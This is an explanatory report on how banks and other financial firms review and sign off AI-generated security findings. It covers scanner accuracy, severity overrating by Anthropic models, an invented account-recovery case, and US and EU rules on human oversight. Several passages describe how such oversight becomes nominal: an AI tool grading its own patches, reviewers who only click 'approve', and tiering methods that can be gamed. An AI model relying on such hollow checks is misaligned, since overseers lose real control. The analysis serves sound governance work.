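# Human review and sign-off of AI-generated security analysis in financial services

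## What is AI-generated security analysis, and how does it reach a decision?

AI-generated security analysis is the output of an AI tool that has examined a computer system for weaknesses an attacker could use. The tool may read source code, design documents or alerts from a running system. It returns findings, each of which is a statement that the system has, or does not have, a security weakness, usually with a severity and an explanation. Banks, insurers, brokers and payment firms use these findings when deciding whether a customer-facing system, such as a banking app or a payment page, is safe enough to release or leave running.

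Software that looks for security flaws in code is decades old. Traditional scanners compare code with a database of known bad patterns, as the security executive TJ Marlin explained in American Banker's *Why Anthropic met with bank CEOs about AI security risks*. Tools built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, instead infer what a piece of code should do and look for places where it does something else. They can find flaws that match no known pattern, but their results are less repeatable. Two scans of the same code can return different results, according to *Use Claude Security*, the AI company Anthropic's guide to a scanning product built on its Claude models.

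### What the tools produce

The most concrete kind of output is a vulnerability in code. Each finding in Claude Security includes the file and line numbers, an account of how an attacker would reach the flaw, a suggested fix and a severity rating of critical, high, medium or low. For example, a search box might pass a user's text straight into a database command. The flaw is critical if anyone on the internet can use it to read and alter records, high if the search box is behind a login, and medium if it is behind a login and exposes only a few harmless fields. The rating therefore depends on facts that the code may not contain, such as who can reach the server. Anthropic tells customers that Claude infers this background from the code and can miss how a company has deployed it.

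An alert verdict is an AI tool's judgment of whether an alert from a live system is an attack or harmless. Monitoring software may raise an alert when, for instance, someone logs in to a customer's account from a new country at three in the morning. The tool can mistake a customer on holiday for an attacker, or clear a careful thief who logs in during office hours. The arrangement is human-in-the-loop if an analyst must approve each verdict before it takes effect, and human-on-the-loop if the tool closes alerts by itself while an analyst monitors it and has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

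Other outputs, such as threat models and architecture reviews, concern a system's design. A threat model is a structured list of the ways someone could attack a system. Threat modelers often start from a data flow diagram, which *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) describes as having four types of element: outside parties, processes, stores of data and the flows between them. They then work through the diagram with a checklist. A common one is STRIDE, developed at Microsoft, which has six headings: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). An architecture review is broader and examines a system's design, including its components, data flows and trust boundaries, for security weaknesses. A trust boundary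 is a point where data crosses from a less trusted part to a more trusted one, as when a phone sends a request to the bank's server.

Errors in a design diagram carry over into both kinds of design analysis. *TRACE* (2026), which compares the common methods, lists STRIDE's known weaknesses, which include dependence on diagram quality, the large number of threats it produces for a complex diagram, and the lack of a built-in ranking. Language models add mistakes of their own. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026), which tested models on mobile-network threats, reproduces one output that classified the reuse of an encryption keystream as repudiation, although the danger is that someone could read secret messages. A specialist would spot that error quickly, but a plausible omission is harder to catch because a new design has no list of correct threats to check against,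 and researchers have typically validated threat models by comparing them with human work, as *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) notes.

The tool may also propose a patch, a change to the code that should remove the flaw. A patch can close one route to the flaw and leave another open, or break something that customers need. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Security*, says that "Nothing ships without your approval." The firm using the tool decides how closely its staff read a patch before approving it.

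### False positives, false negatives and triage

A false positive is a reported weakness that is not real. For example, the tool might flag a form for allowing unlimited passcode guesses when a separate gateway already blocks anyone after five. A false negative is a real weakness that the tool missed or declared harmless, such as a five-guess limit that resets whenever the user restarts the app. Triage means deciding which findings are real, how serious they are and what happens to them next.

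Published figures on AI-generated security analysis can show how many reported flaws are false positives, which may each take a reviewer an afternoon, but they don't count the flaws that the models missed, because those never reach a reviewer. By 2 November 2026 the public dashboard of Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate flaws that its models had found in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed about a sixth of them (6,376) and judged 94.2% of those to be real. That rate is high, but it includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the software's maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic also cautions that the firms may have wrongly confirmed or rejected some findings.

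None of this shows how many flaws the models missed. Counting misses requires code with known flaws. *RealVuln* (2026) provides 26 deliberately vulnerable programs with 796 hand-labelled findings and 120 traps that test for false alarms. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) counted warnings and false positives on recent real-world projects but did not measure the detection rate there. Similarly, a bank with a new feature can check what the tool reported but has no list of known flaws to show what it missed.

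Software maintainers can also reject more findings than hired reviewers do. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic service that leaves validation to the maintainers. They confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. The count comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and has persistently criticized Anthropic's figures. One project cannot overturn a rate drawn from thousands of reviews, but it is a reason to check who judged the findings before trusting a vendor's accuracy figure.

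A finding can also be real but have the wrong severity rating. By May 2026, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws rated high or critical by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that 1,587 were real but only 1,094 deserved one of those two ratings. The model had therefore overrated 493 real flaws and reported 165 that were not real, a ratio of about three to one. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, also found that Claude gave higher ratings than the maintainers did. Among findings rated by both, Claude put 91.5% in the top two grades, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Ratings can also be too low. Epoch AI, a research group, relays reports from Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks that Mythos Preview could chain low-severity bugs into a high-severity attack, which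 a list that rates each bug separately would not reveal.

### An invented case: the account-recovery feature

A bank is about to release a new account-recovery feature in its mobile app. To regain access, customers photograph an identity document, enter a code from a text message and choose a new password. An AI tool reads the feature's source code and design documents and returns 40 findings. Thirty-nine are reported weaknesses, and the other is an incorrect verdict of "no issue" on how login sessions expire.

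A session keeps a customer logged in from one screen to the next. The designers wrote that a password reset ends every open session, but the code ends only the session on the phone that requested the reset. Sessions on other devices last 30 days and are managed by an older service, whose code nobody gave the tool. A thief who is already logged in on another device therefore stays logged in after the victim resets the password.

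The findings travel like this:

1. An engineer chooses which code and documents the tool will read. The error starts here. A colleague may compare the choice with a map of the live system, or may not.
2. The tool filters its own candidates before it reports anything, as Claude Security does. Nobody at the bank looks at what it discards.
3. The 39 reported weaknesses become tickets. Reviewer routing, the rules that decide which person sees which finding and by when, sends them to a security engineer. The "no issue" verdict calls for no action, so it gets no ticket. It sits in an appendix that a person may or may not open.
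4. The security engineer does triage, trying to reproduce each weakness, and throws out nine false positives and six duplicates. A person certainly looks at this point, though a tired one may fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice or to miss what it did not flag. A mistaken dismissal can last: in Claude Security, dismissed findings do not reappear in later scans.
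5. Of the 24 weaknesses left, the tool rated 14 high or critical. The engineer lowers six of those ratings and keeps eight. In a busier week the engineer might have taken the tool's ratings as they stood, and the ratings determine how fast each repair must happen and how senior a person must approve any delay.
6. Developers repair the eight serious weaknesses and eleven lesser ones, mostly with patches that the tool wrote. A second developer reads each patch, or just clicks "approve". For the last five, the manager responsible for the app signs a risk acceptance, a recorded decision to live with a known weakness.
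7. The tool rechecks the new code and marks 19 findings as fixed. A tester may repeat the attacks by hand. If nobody does, the bank is relying on the tool to grade its own patches.
8. A release manager reads a one-page summary (40 findings, nothing high or critical still open, five risks accepted) and gives sign-off, a recorded approval by a named person with the authority to accept or reject a result.

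The feature goes live with the session flaw, although the release manager's sign-off covers session expiry. From the fourth step on, several competent people worked carefully, but only on weaknesses the tool had reported. To catch the flaw, someone would have had to question the scope, open the appendix or test the feature without starting from the tool's list.

Real banks use similar processes. The consultancy Deloitte describes severity scores, repair-ticket queues, escalation chains and scheduled patching windows, and argues that banks built these to maintain control, not to handle the number of flaws that AI now finds. It suggests letting security teams take some actions, such as switching off a vulnerable feature, without waiting for a committee. That would remove delay, but also some of the points at which a second person checks the decision.

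### Who does what in a regulated firm

Financial firms commonly divide the work among three groups, which the industry calls the three lines of defence. Developers and security staff build, run and protect the system, and are responsible for its risks day to day. Everyone in the account-recovery case so far belongs to this group. An independent risk function sets limits and challenges the first group's judgements. For example, it might dispute one of the five risk acceptances or ask what evidence the bank has about the tool's misses. Internal audit later checks whether both groups followed the firm's own rules, and reports to the board.

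Independent review means review by someone who neither built the system nor is responsible for running it. A security engineer on the app's own team would probably not qualify. Independent reviewers could still miss the session flaw. If the risk staff and auditors work from the same tickets and one-page summary as the release manager, they have no more reason than the release manager to ask about session expiry.

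### Binding rules, guidance and contracts

Whether a firm must involve a person in any of the eight steps depends on laws, guidance and standards, which bind it to different degrees. A binding rule is a statute or regulation that an authority can enforce, such as the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which requires US financial firms to protect customer information. Supervisory guidance states what a regulator looks for. It is not enforceable law, but a bank that ignores it can expect hard questions at its next examination. One example is the Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk management, the practices by which banks validate, monitor and govern the quantitative models they rely on. A contractual standard binds a firm because the firm agreed to it. Card networks, for example, use contracts to require firms that handle card payments to follow the PCI Data Security Standard. A firm may also follow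 a standard voluntarily, without a contract.

People in the industry often don't distinguish between laws and regulatory guidance. Marlin, speaking to American Banker, listed the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the Federal Reserve's model guidance and securities disclosure rules together as reasons for a bank to document its response to new AI risks, although a bank cannot violate the guidance in the same sense that it can violate the Act.

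### Why the matter became urgent in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because of the damage it could do to other people's software. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, written for the International Monetary Fund, that in internal tests the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, including one flaw that was 27 years old.

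The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of some of the largest US banks. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) named the chiefs of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. American Banker reported that the meeting was at the White House with Anthropic executives present, but Bloomberg said it was at the Treasury, as did White House adviser Kevin Hassett, whose remarks appear in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The Bank of Canada met its country's major banks that Friday. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said the model could "crack the whole cyber risk world open". American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos*, which reported his remark,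 also noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had watched the model complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, but that the simulation had no active defenders.

Adrian and colleagues argue that the danger comes from scale, because banks share cloud services, operating systems and open-source code. An attacker who finds one flaw quickly may be able to use it against many banks at once.

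The same capability also adds to the banks' own review queues. Goldman Sachs' chief executive told analysts that month that the bank already had Mythos and was using it for defence, and Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase said of the model, "It shows a lot more vulnerabilities need to be fixed." By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners in Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for defenders, had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic said the bottleneck was the human capacity to triage, report and patch them. By October the programme had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

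The time available to fix flaws has also shrunk. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the period the company normally allows before publishing a flaw from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest. Pape (2026) reported in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* that US regulators had set no formal expectations when the European Central Bank told banks in May to fix their technology faster.

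## What do United States rules require?

No binding rule in US financial regulation requires a person to check an AI tool's security findings. Firms must test their systems, and some testing rules specify who must carry out a test or review the results. These rules apply in the same way whether the tester is a consultant, a pattern-matching scanner or a language model. Any legal duty for a US bank to have a person review AI-generated findings would have to come from these testing rules, and under some of them the duty is weak.

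In 2023 the New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates state-chartered banks and insurers, declined to add a section on AI to its cybersecurity regulation, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI*. The department expected firms to cover AI in their ordinary risk assessments instead. Federal examiners also had no AI-specific rulebook and were extending their existing tools to cover AI, according to a Reuters report relayed by Tolomia (2026) in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*.

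### The gap in the model risk guidance

For fifteen years, US banks had guidance on how to check a model before relying on it. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011, and the industry usually calls it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It described validation by people independent of the model's development and use, and "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough skill and standing to get a model changed. A bank that treated its AI code scanner as a model therefore had a reason to have someone independent examine it.

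On 17 April 2026, ten days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced that text with new guidance, issued as SR 26-2 by the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 by the OCC. The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text, code or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions towards a goal with little supervision. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) gives only one reason for the exclusion, which is that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

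The guidance also defines a model narrowly, as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. This excludes rule-based software with no such theory behind it, such as a traditional scanner that matches code against known bad patterns. A statistical system that scores how unusual each login looks is probably covered, because the score is a quantitative estimate. A language model that reads source code and returns findings is not covered. If a bank feeds the login scores to a language model that decides whether each alert is an attack, the guidance covers the scores but not the decision.

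A bank gains little if its scanner falls outside the guidance, because the guidance is not binding even for the models it covers. The OCC stated that it contains no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", which makes it weaker than most supervisory guidance. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism, which presumably leaves an examiner free to criticize a bank whose careless use of a model has also broken a rule or caused a loss. All three agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

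The agencies withdrew SR 11-7 outright, so a risk officer who wants an independent check on the AI scanner can no longer cite a federal model-risk document that might cover it, and has to argue from the bank's own policies. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, complains that bankers now have to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, for themselves.

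The exclusion doesn't change a bank's other duties. The bank must still protect customer information and test its defences, and the OCC still expects it to operate safely, soundly and lawfully whether its technology is old or new, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). A bank can therefore cite the exclusion when asked about model validation, but not when asked whether it tested the security of its login page.

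When it announced the guidance, the OCC (2026) said that the three agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects public comments and imposes no requirements. According to Tolomia, it was still only planned in early July.

The OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine examination, Tolomia reported, citing a Reuters account based on three people with knowledge of the matter. Examiners ask how a bank structures human review, which people or roles may step in when a system fails, and whether anyone can switch the system off. They have mostly been gathering facts and have not ordered particular practices. A bank that could not say who reviews its scanner's findings would be in an uncomfortable position with examiners, but it would not have broken a rule by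 lacking an answer.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*. The bulletin uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence, following an executive order that adopted the term that autumn.

The OCC wrote the framework for its examiners and instructs them to fit their work to the importance of each use of AI and not to treat AI as a separate risk category. Otherwise, examiners may use the framework as they see fit. It sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's client alert, nevertheless recommends it as a view of what examiners may consider. That seems right, because this information is useful to banks even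 though the framework doesn't bind them.

The framework covers the generative and agentic AI that the April guidance left out. According to a footnote in the OCC document, the new framework is more applicable to these types of AI, while the April principles apply to other AI. One of the framework's sixteen components covers two forms of human control: human-in-the-loop (approval before use) and human-on-the-loop (monitoring, with the authority and practical ability to intervene).

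Both definitions are more demanding than they look. The AI tool wrongly reported "no issue" with how login sessions expire in the account-recovery feature, and the bank used that output when it released the feature, although nobody had looked at it. Under the OCC's definition, that finding had no human in the loop, even if the security engineer reviewed the other 39 carefully. "Practical ability" is just as strict. An analyst who arrives in the morning to find that a tool closed 4,000 alerts overnight may have full authority to reopen any of them, but a thief behind one of those alerts would already have had all night to act.

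How much human control is enough depends, in Morrison Foerster's summary, on potential consequences, autonomy, reversibility and operating volume, among other factors. For security findings they work out roughly as follows:

- Consequence is the harm a wrong result could do. A missed flaw in account recovery can cost customers their savings, while one in a page of branch opening hours probably costs nobody anything.
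- Autonomy is how much the tool does without asking. Some tools only write a report, and others change the code or close the alert.
- Reversibility is whether the bank can undo the result. It can usually withdraw a bad patch the same day. It may never recover money that a thief has moved abroad.
- Volume is how many results the tool produces. One engineer can read 40 findings, but a monitoring tool may return thousands of verdicts a day.

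The first three factors all support more human control as the stakes rise. But a bank could cite volume as a reason for either closer review or monitoring alone, because more verdicts create more chances of a serious mistake and also make it impractical to approve each one.

The framework ends with an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers and definitions of those tiers, none of which banks have to adopt. A bank may classify a use of AI by its potential consequences, how much power to act the bank has given it, and the degree of human oversight. These matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. Morrison Foerster lists further factors a bank might weigh, including the sensitivity of the data, how well anyone can explain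 the result, and what the system has permission to access.

A code scanner is hard to classify on this basis. It belongs in a low tier only if someone would catch its mistakes before they affected customers. A bank might put it there, with the drafting assistant, because it moves no money and changes nothing by itself. But when a release manager relies on the scanner having reported no problems, its output partly determines whether the code is released.

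There is also a circularity in the method. Human oversight is one of the things that can determine a tier, and the tier in turn helps to determine how much human oversight a use needs. A bank could add a reviewer who clicks "approve" on everything, count that as oversight, put the tool in a lower tier and conclude that it needs less review. An examiner would have to look at what the reviewer does in order to notice. (Banks can also use tiers to decide which reviewer sees a finding.)

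The framework's wording is similarly cautious and imposes no requirements. Control "could" increase with consequences, and higher-consequence uses "may" warrant more direct human oversight and more independent validation. The OCC followed its own advice when it prepared the framework with the help of AI and recorded that the content had been "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human". It did not name that person, so the note falls short of a sign-off.

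### Independent testing at banks

The binding text that comes closest to a review duty for banks dates from 2001. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act required the federal banking agencies to set standards for protecting customer information, and they did so in what are now called the *Interagency Guidelines Establishing Information Security Standards*. For national banks, the guidelines appear in Appendix B to Part 30 of the banking regulations.

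Despite their name, these guidelines belong with the binding rules. The agencies issued them under a statute that lets a regulator demand a corrective plan from a bank that fails to meet them, and issue an enforceable order if the bank does not produce the plan or carry it out. The model risk guidance does not have comparable force, although its name is similar.

The guidelines require each bank to regularly test the key controls, systems and procedures of its information security programme. The bank's risk assessment determines how often and by what method. Independent third parties, or staff independent of those who develop or maintain the security programme, should conduct or review the tests. The guidelines use "shall" for testing and "should" for independence, which gives a bank slightly more discretion over independence.

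In the account-recovery case, the rule that a password reset ends every open session is a control on access to customer information, and a bank would find it hard to argue that it is not a key control. The security engineer who ran the scan and did the triage helps to maintain the security programme, so that engineer's review would not count as independent. Someone from internal audit, the risk function or an outside firm would have to conduct or review the test. The guidelines require independence from the security programme but not from the app, so a developer from the app team might qualify on a literal reading. A bank that wants a reviewer who neither built the system nor runs it has to require more than the guidelines do.

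It is less clear whether the independent party has to be human. A bank might argue that a scanner bought from an outside vendor is an independent third party because the vendor has no stake in the bank's code, and the wording does not explicitly rule this out. But "staff" can only mean people, and when the agencies wrote "third parties" beside it in 2001, a third party that could test a bank's security was a firm with employees. A stronger, practical objection is that the scanner's results depend too heavily on the bank's security staff for it to be independent of them, whoever sold it. The bank's engineers choose what the scanner reads, configure it and dismiss the findings they disagree with. In the account-recovery case, the error arose when an engineer left out the older session service's code.

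The guidelines support, by inference, a limited duty of human review. They don't state how thorough the review must be, so an auditor who reads only the one-page summary has arguably reviewed the test. They also don't tie testing to releases. If the bank's risk assessment calls for an independent test every autumn, a feature launched in January can run for nine months before anyone outside the security team examines it.

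### Lenders and payment firms outside the banking system

The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule applies to financial firms that no banking agency supervises, such as mortgage brokers, payday lenders and many money transmitters. It is a regulation under the same Act and is more detailed than the bank guidelines. A covered firm must appoint a "Qualified Individual" to oversee its security programme, have qualified security staff run or oversee the programme, follow secure development practices for software it writes to handle customer information, and test its safeguards regularly.

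Under the testing provision, a firm can either monitor its systems continuously or commission both a penetration test every year and a vulnerability assessment at least every six months and after any material change to its operations. A penetration test is a simulated attack, and in the rule's definition "assessors" carry it out. A vulnerability assessment may be a scan for publicly known flaws. Firms that hold information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from this provision.

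The rule has no equivalent of the sentence on independence that applies to banks. It also allows better automation to reduce the human part of the work. A lender whose AI tool effectively detects, around the clock, changes that might create vulnerabilities can drop the annual penetration test, the only point at which the rule clearly calls for a person to test the system. The Qualified Individual would still oversee the programme, but that is very different from reading its findings.

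Under the commission's rule, a firm that replaces multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) with another control must have the Qualified Individual's written approval. The rule has no similar requirement for closing a finding or accepting a scan's clean result. This contrast is good evidence that US rules do not specifically mention human review of security findings, whether or not an AI tool produced them.

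### New York's testing rules

New York's cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, is the most specific binding rule. It covers firms licensed or chartered by the Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* lists New York-chartered banks and trust companies, licensed branches of foreign banks, insurers, brokers and holders of the state's virtual-currency licence. The list does not include banks with a national charter from the OCC. Contracts can impose the same obligations on covered firms' suppliers.

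Section 500.5 deals with vulnerabilities. As amended in 2023, it requires a covered firm to have written policies designed to ensure three kinds of work:

1. A qualified internal or external party carries out a penetration test at least once a year, from both inside and outside the firm's systems.
2. The firm runs automated scans, and manually reviews the systems that the scans do not cover. It does this as often as its risk assessment indicates, and promptly after any material change to a system.
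3. The firm repairs vulnerabilities in good time, starting with those that pose the greatest risk to it.

The first item legally requires the tester to be skilled but does not require independence, so the security engineer from the account-recovery case could do the job if qualified. The largest covered firms must also have independent audits of their security programmes, which restores some independence at the programme level.

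The second item is unusual because it explicitly requires manual work. Section 500.5 has a person review the systems that the tool did not cover, whereas a human-in-the-loop arrangement usually has a person check what the tool found. In the account-recovery case, the uncovered systems were the right place to look, because the session flaw was in an older service whose code nobody had given to the tool. If the bank had been in New York and no scan of any kind had covered that service, someone would have had to review it by hand promptly after the change.

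This protection is limited because the bank could meet the requirement by scanning the older service every month with a different tool and still miss the flaw, which lies in how the two services fit together. As AI tools become able to read more kinds of system, less will need manual review. A firm that scans everything could comply fully with this item without reviewing anything by hand.

Section 500.8 covers software development. Sidley quotes its requirement for written procedures "designed to ensure the use of secure development practices" in applications a firm builds, along with procedures for evaluating or testing the security of those it buys. The chief information security officer, or a qualified deputy, must review these procedures at least annually. This gives an identifiable person a definite task, but the task is to review the procedures. If a bank's procedure said "the AI tool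 scans every release and a developer approves its patches," the officer could review it each year without examining any of the tool's findings.

A third provision, Section 500.9, could matter more than either. It requires a firm to update its risk assessment every year and whenever a change in technology materially alters its cyber risk. Handing code review to an AI tool may well be such a change. The firm would then have to consider what the tool could miss and adjust its controls. Its scanning schedule depends on the same assessment, so identifying gaps in the tool's coverage could lead to more manual testing. Senior managers also certify compliance with the regulation every year, which gives them a reason to want those gaps documented.

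### New York's letters of May 2026

On 21 May 2026 the department published two letters to the firms it regulates, one on periods of heightened cyber threat in general and the other on frontier AI models that find and exploit vulnerabilities. Both state that they create no new legal requirements. Of all US financial texts, the second letter comes closest to addressing AI security findings.

The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) recommends that firms confirm their secure programming practices, which "may include" extra checks, overseen by a person, on AI-written code before it goes live. Firms that use AI to find and fix vulnerabilities should also guard against unknown changes to their code and accidental damage to code they need, according to Mayer Brown's *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters* (2026).

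Both recommendations concern what the AI writes. In the account-recovery case, they apply to the patches but not to the 40 findings. The tool had produced most of the patches, and a second developer was supposed to read them. A person who followed the letter exactly would check that a patch was safe to install, but not whether the flaw was real, whether its severity rating was right or what else the tool had missed. The recommendation that comes closest to addressing those questions is that firms reassess how they judge the criticality of vulnerabilities. An AI tool's tendency to overrate vulnerabilities would be a good reason to do so.

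Law firms' summaries can make the letter sound firmer than it is. Davis Wright Tremaine writes that the department advises firms to perform additional testing "including human oversight". The department's own wording, as Sidley quotes it, is "may include". A compliance officer who works from the summary alone might record human oversight as an instruction when the department offered it as an example.

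The letters still carry more weight than the federal model risk guidance. Sidley notes that the department has cited earlier industry letters in consent orders, the settlements that end its enforcement cases. Davis Wright Tremaine expects examiners to ask any firm that uses AI to write or repair code what testing and human oversight apply before release. The letter imposes no requirements of its own, so a firm that ignored it would not be in breach. But if a bad AI-written patch later exposed customer data, the department could cite the letter as a warning when arguing that the firm's practices under section 500.8 were inadequate.

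### State examiners and brokers

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September, the agencies' umbrella group published the playbook, which contains questions, documents and risk tiers for examining banks' use of AI. Like the OCC's framework, it is optional for examiners, but it covers state-chartered banks, many of which are small. The federal model risk guidance is least relevant to small banks. If a community bank buys its app and its AI scanner from the same supplier, a state examiner using the playbook may be the first official to ask who checks the scanner's results.

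The Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation S-P requires brokers to have written policies for safeguarding customer information. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, also requires each member firm to maintain a supervisory system under its Rule 3110. The system must include written procedures and designated supervisors, and be reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities laws and FINRA's own rules. Most brokers must belong to FINRA, so the rule binds them much as a regulation would.

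In Regulatory Notice 24-09, from June 2024, FINRA reminded firms that its technology-neutral rules continue to apply when firms use generative AI. FINRA has said it does not intend separate rules for AI. A firm that relies on a generative AI tool in its supervisory system should have procedures covering, among other things, the tool's reliability and accuracy.

Rule 3110 applies only indirectly to security findings, because it is chiefly about supervising people, such as a broker who recommends unsuitable shares. A firm could reasonably read it, together with Regulation S-P, as requiring a responsible supervisor for the process that protects customer accounts, including any AI scanner in that process. Reading it as requiring that supervisor to approve each finding would be a stretch.

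### What each text requires of a person

A bank could satisfy every US text that applies to it and still release the account-recovery feature with the session flaw. Suppose the bank has a New York charter, and a qualified tester ran a penetration test on its systems last spring, before the feature existed. Separate scans cover the new app and the older session service, so no manual review is due. An internal auditor reviewed summaries of the year's tests, the security chief reread the development procedures, and a developer approved the patches. The rules did not require any of them to open the appendix with the incorrect "no issue" verdict.

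| Text | Legal force | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 (model risk) | Supervisory guidance, with no criticism for non-compliance alone | Nothing for generative or agentic AI, which is out of scope |
| OCC Bulletin 2026-54 ("super intelligence") | Aid for examiners that sets no expectations for banks | Nothing; examiners may consider whether a person approves or monitors the AI's output |
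| Interagency information security guidelines | Binding on banks, through corrective plans and orders | Independent staff or outsiders should conduct or review tests of key controls |
| FTC Safeguards Rule | Binding on non-bank financial firms | A Qualified Individual oversees the programme; assessors run a yearly penetration test unless the firm has effective continuous monitoring |
| 23 NYCRR 500.5 (vulnerabilities) | Binding on firms licensed or chartered by New York's department | A qualified party runs a yearly penetration test; someone manually reviews systems that scans do not cover |
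| 23 NYCRR 500.8 (software development) | Binding on the same firms | The security chief or a qualified deputy reviews the development procedures every year |
| New York's letters of May 2026 | Supervisory guidance, though the department has cited earlier letters in enforcement | Nothing; the department suggests human oversight of AI-written code before release |
| State examiners' AI playbook | Aid for examiners | Nothing; bank staff may have to answer the examiner's questions |
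| FINRA Rule 3110 | Binding on member brokers | Designated supervisors carry out the firm's written procedures, with no specific duty to review security findings |

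## What do European Union rules require?

In the European Union, the relevant duties come mainly from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which governs technology risk in financial firms and has no special rules for AI. Under DORA and its technical standards, independent parties must test a firm's systems, the firm must review source code before release, and whoever approves a change must be independent of whoever made it. These duties are firmer than their US counterparts, but they only imply that humans must review AI-generated findings. Most of the EU's AI Act does not apply to a bank's code scanner, because its human oversight rules cover only systems it classes as high-risk, and a tool used purely for security is not normally one of them.

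### What Article 14 demands

Article 14 of the AI Act is mainly a design rule. The provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, must build it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, under which the overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
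- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires the deployer (the firm that uses the system) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

All of this would help a scanner's reviewers. In the account-recovery case, an engineer who understood the tool's limits would have known that it had never scanned the code of the older session service. Article 14 requires that someone be able to step in, but it does not generally require anyone to approve each output. This is closer to human-on-the-loop than to human-in-the-loop. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where the deployer may not act on a match until two competent people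 have separately confirmed it. Police and border authorities may be exempt from that rule. A bank that voluntarily applied Article 14 to its scanner would therefore still have to decide which findings need sign-off.

### Why a security tool is usually not high-risk

An AI system can be classified as high-risk in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the product-safety laws in Annex I of the Act and needs an outside conformity assessment. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring or managing staff.

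A banking app is not an Annex I product. The Annex III entry that sounds most like security is critical infrastructure. It covers safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but does not list banking.

Recital 55 excludes security tools more directly. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, components meant only for cybersecurity "should not qualify as safety components". A recital explains a law's purpose and guides its interpretation, but is not binding by itself. The European Commission follows this one on its *Critical Infrastructure* page, where an AI system that monitors an energy grid's network traffic and alerts staff to intrusions is given as an example outside the high-risk category. It would be odd to treat a tool that reads a banking app's code as high-risk when one that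 guards a power grid is not.

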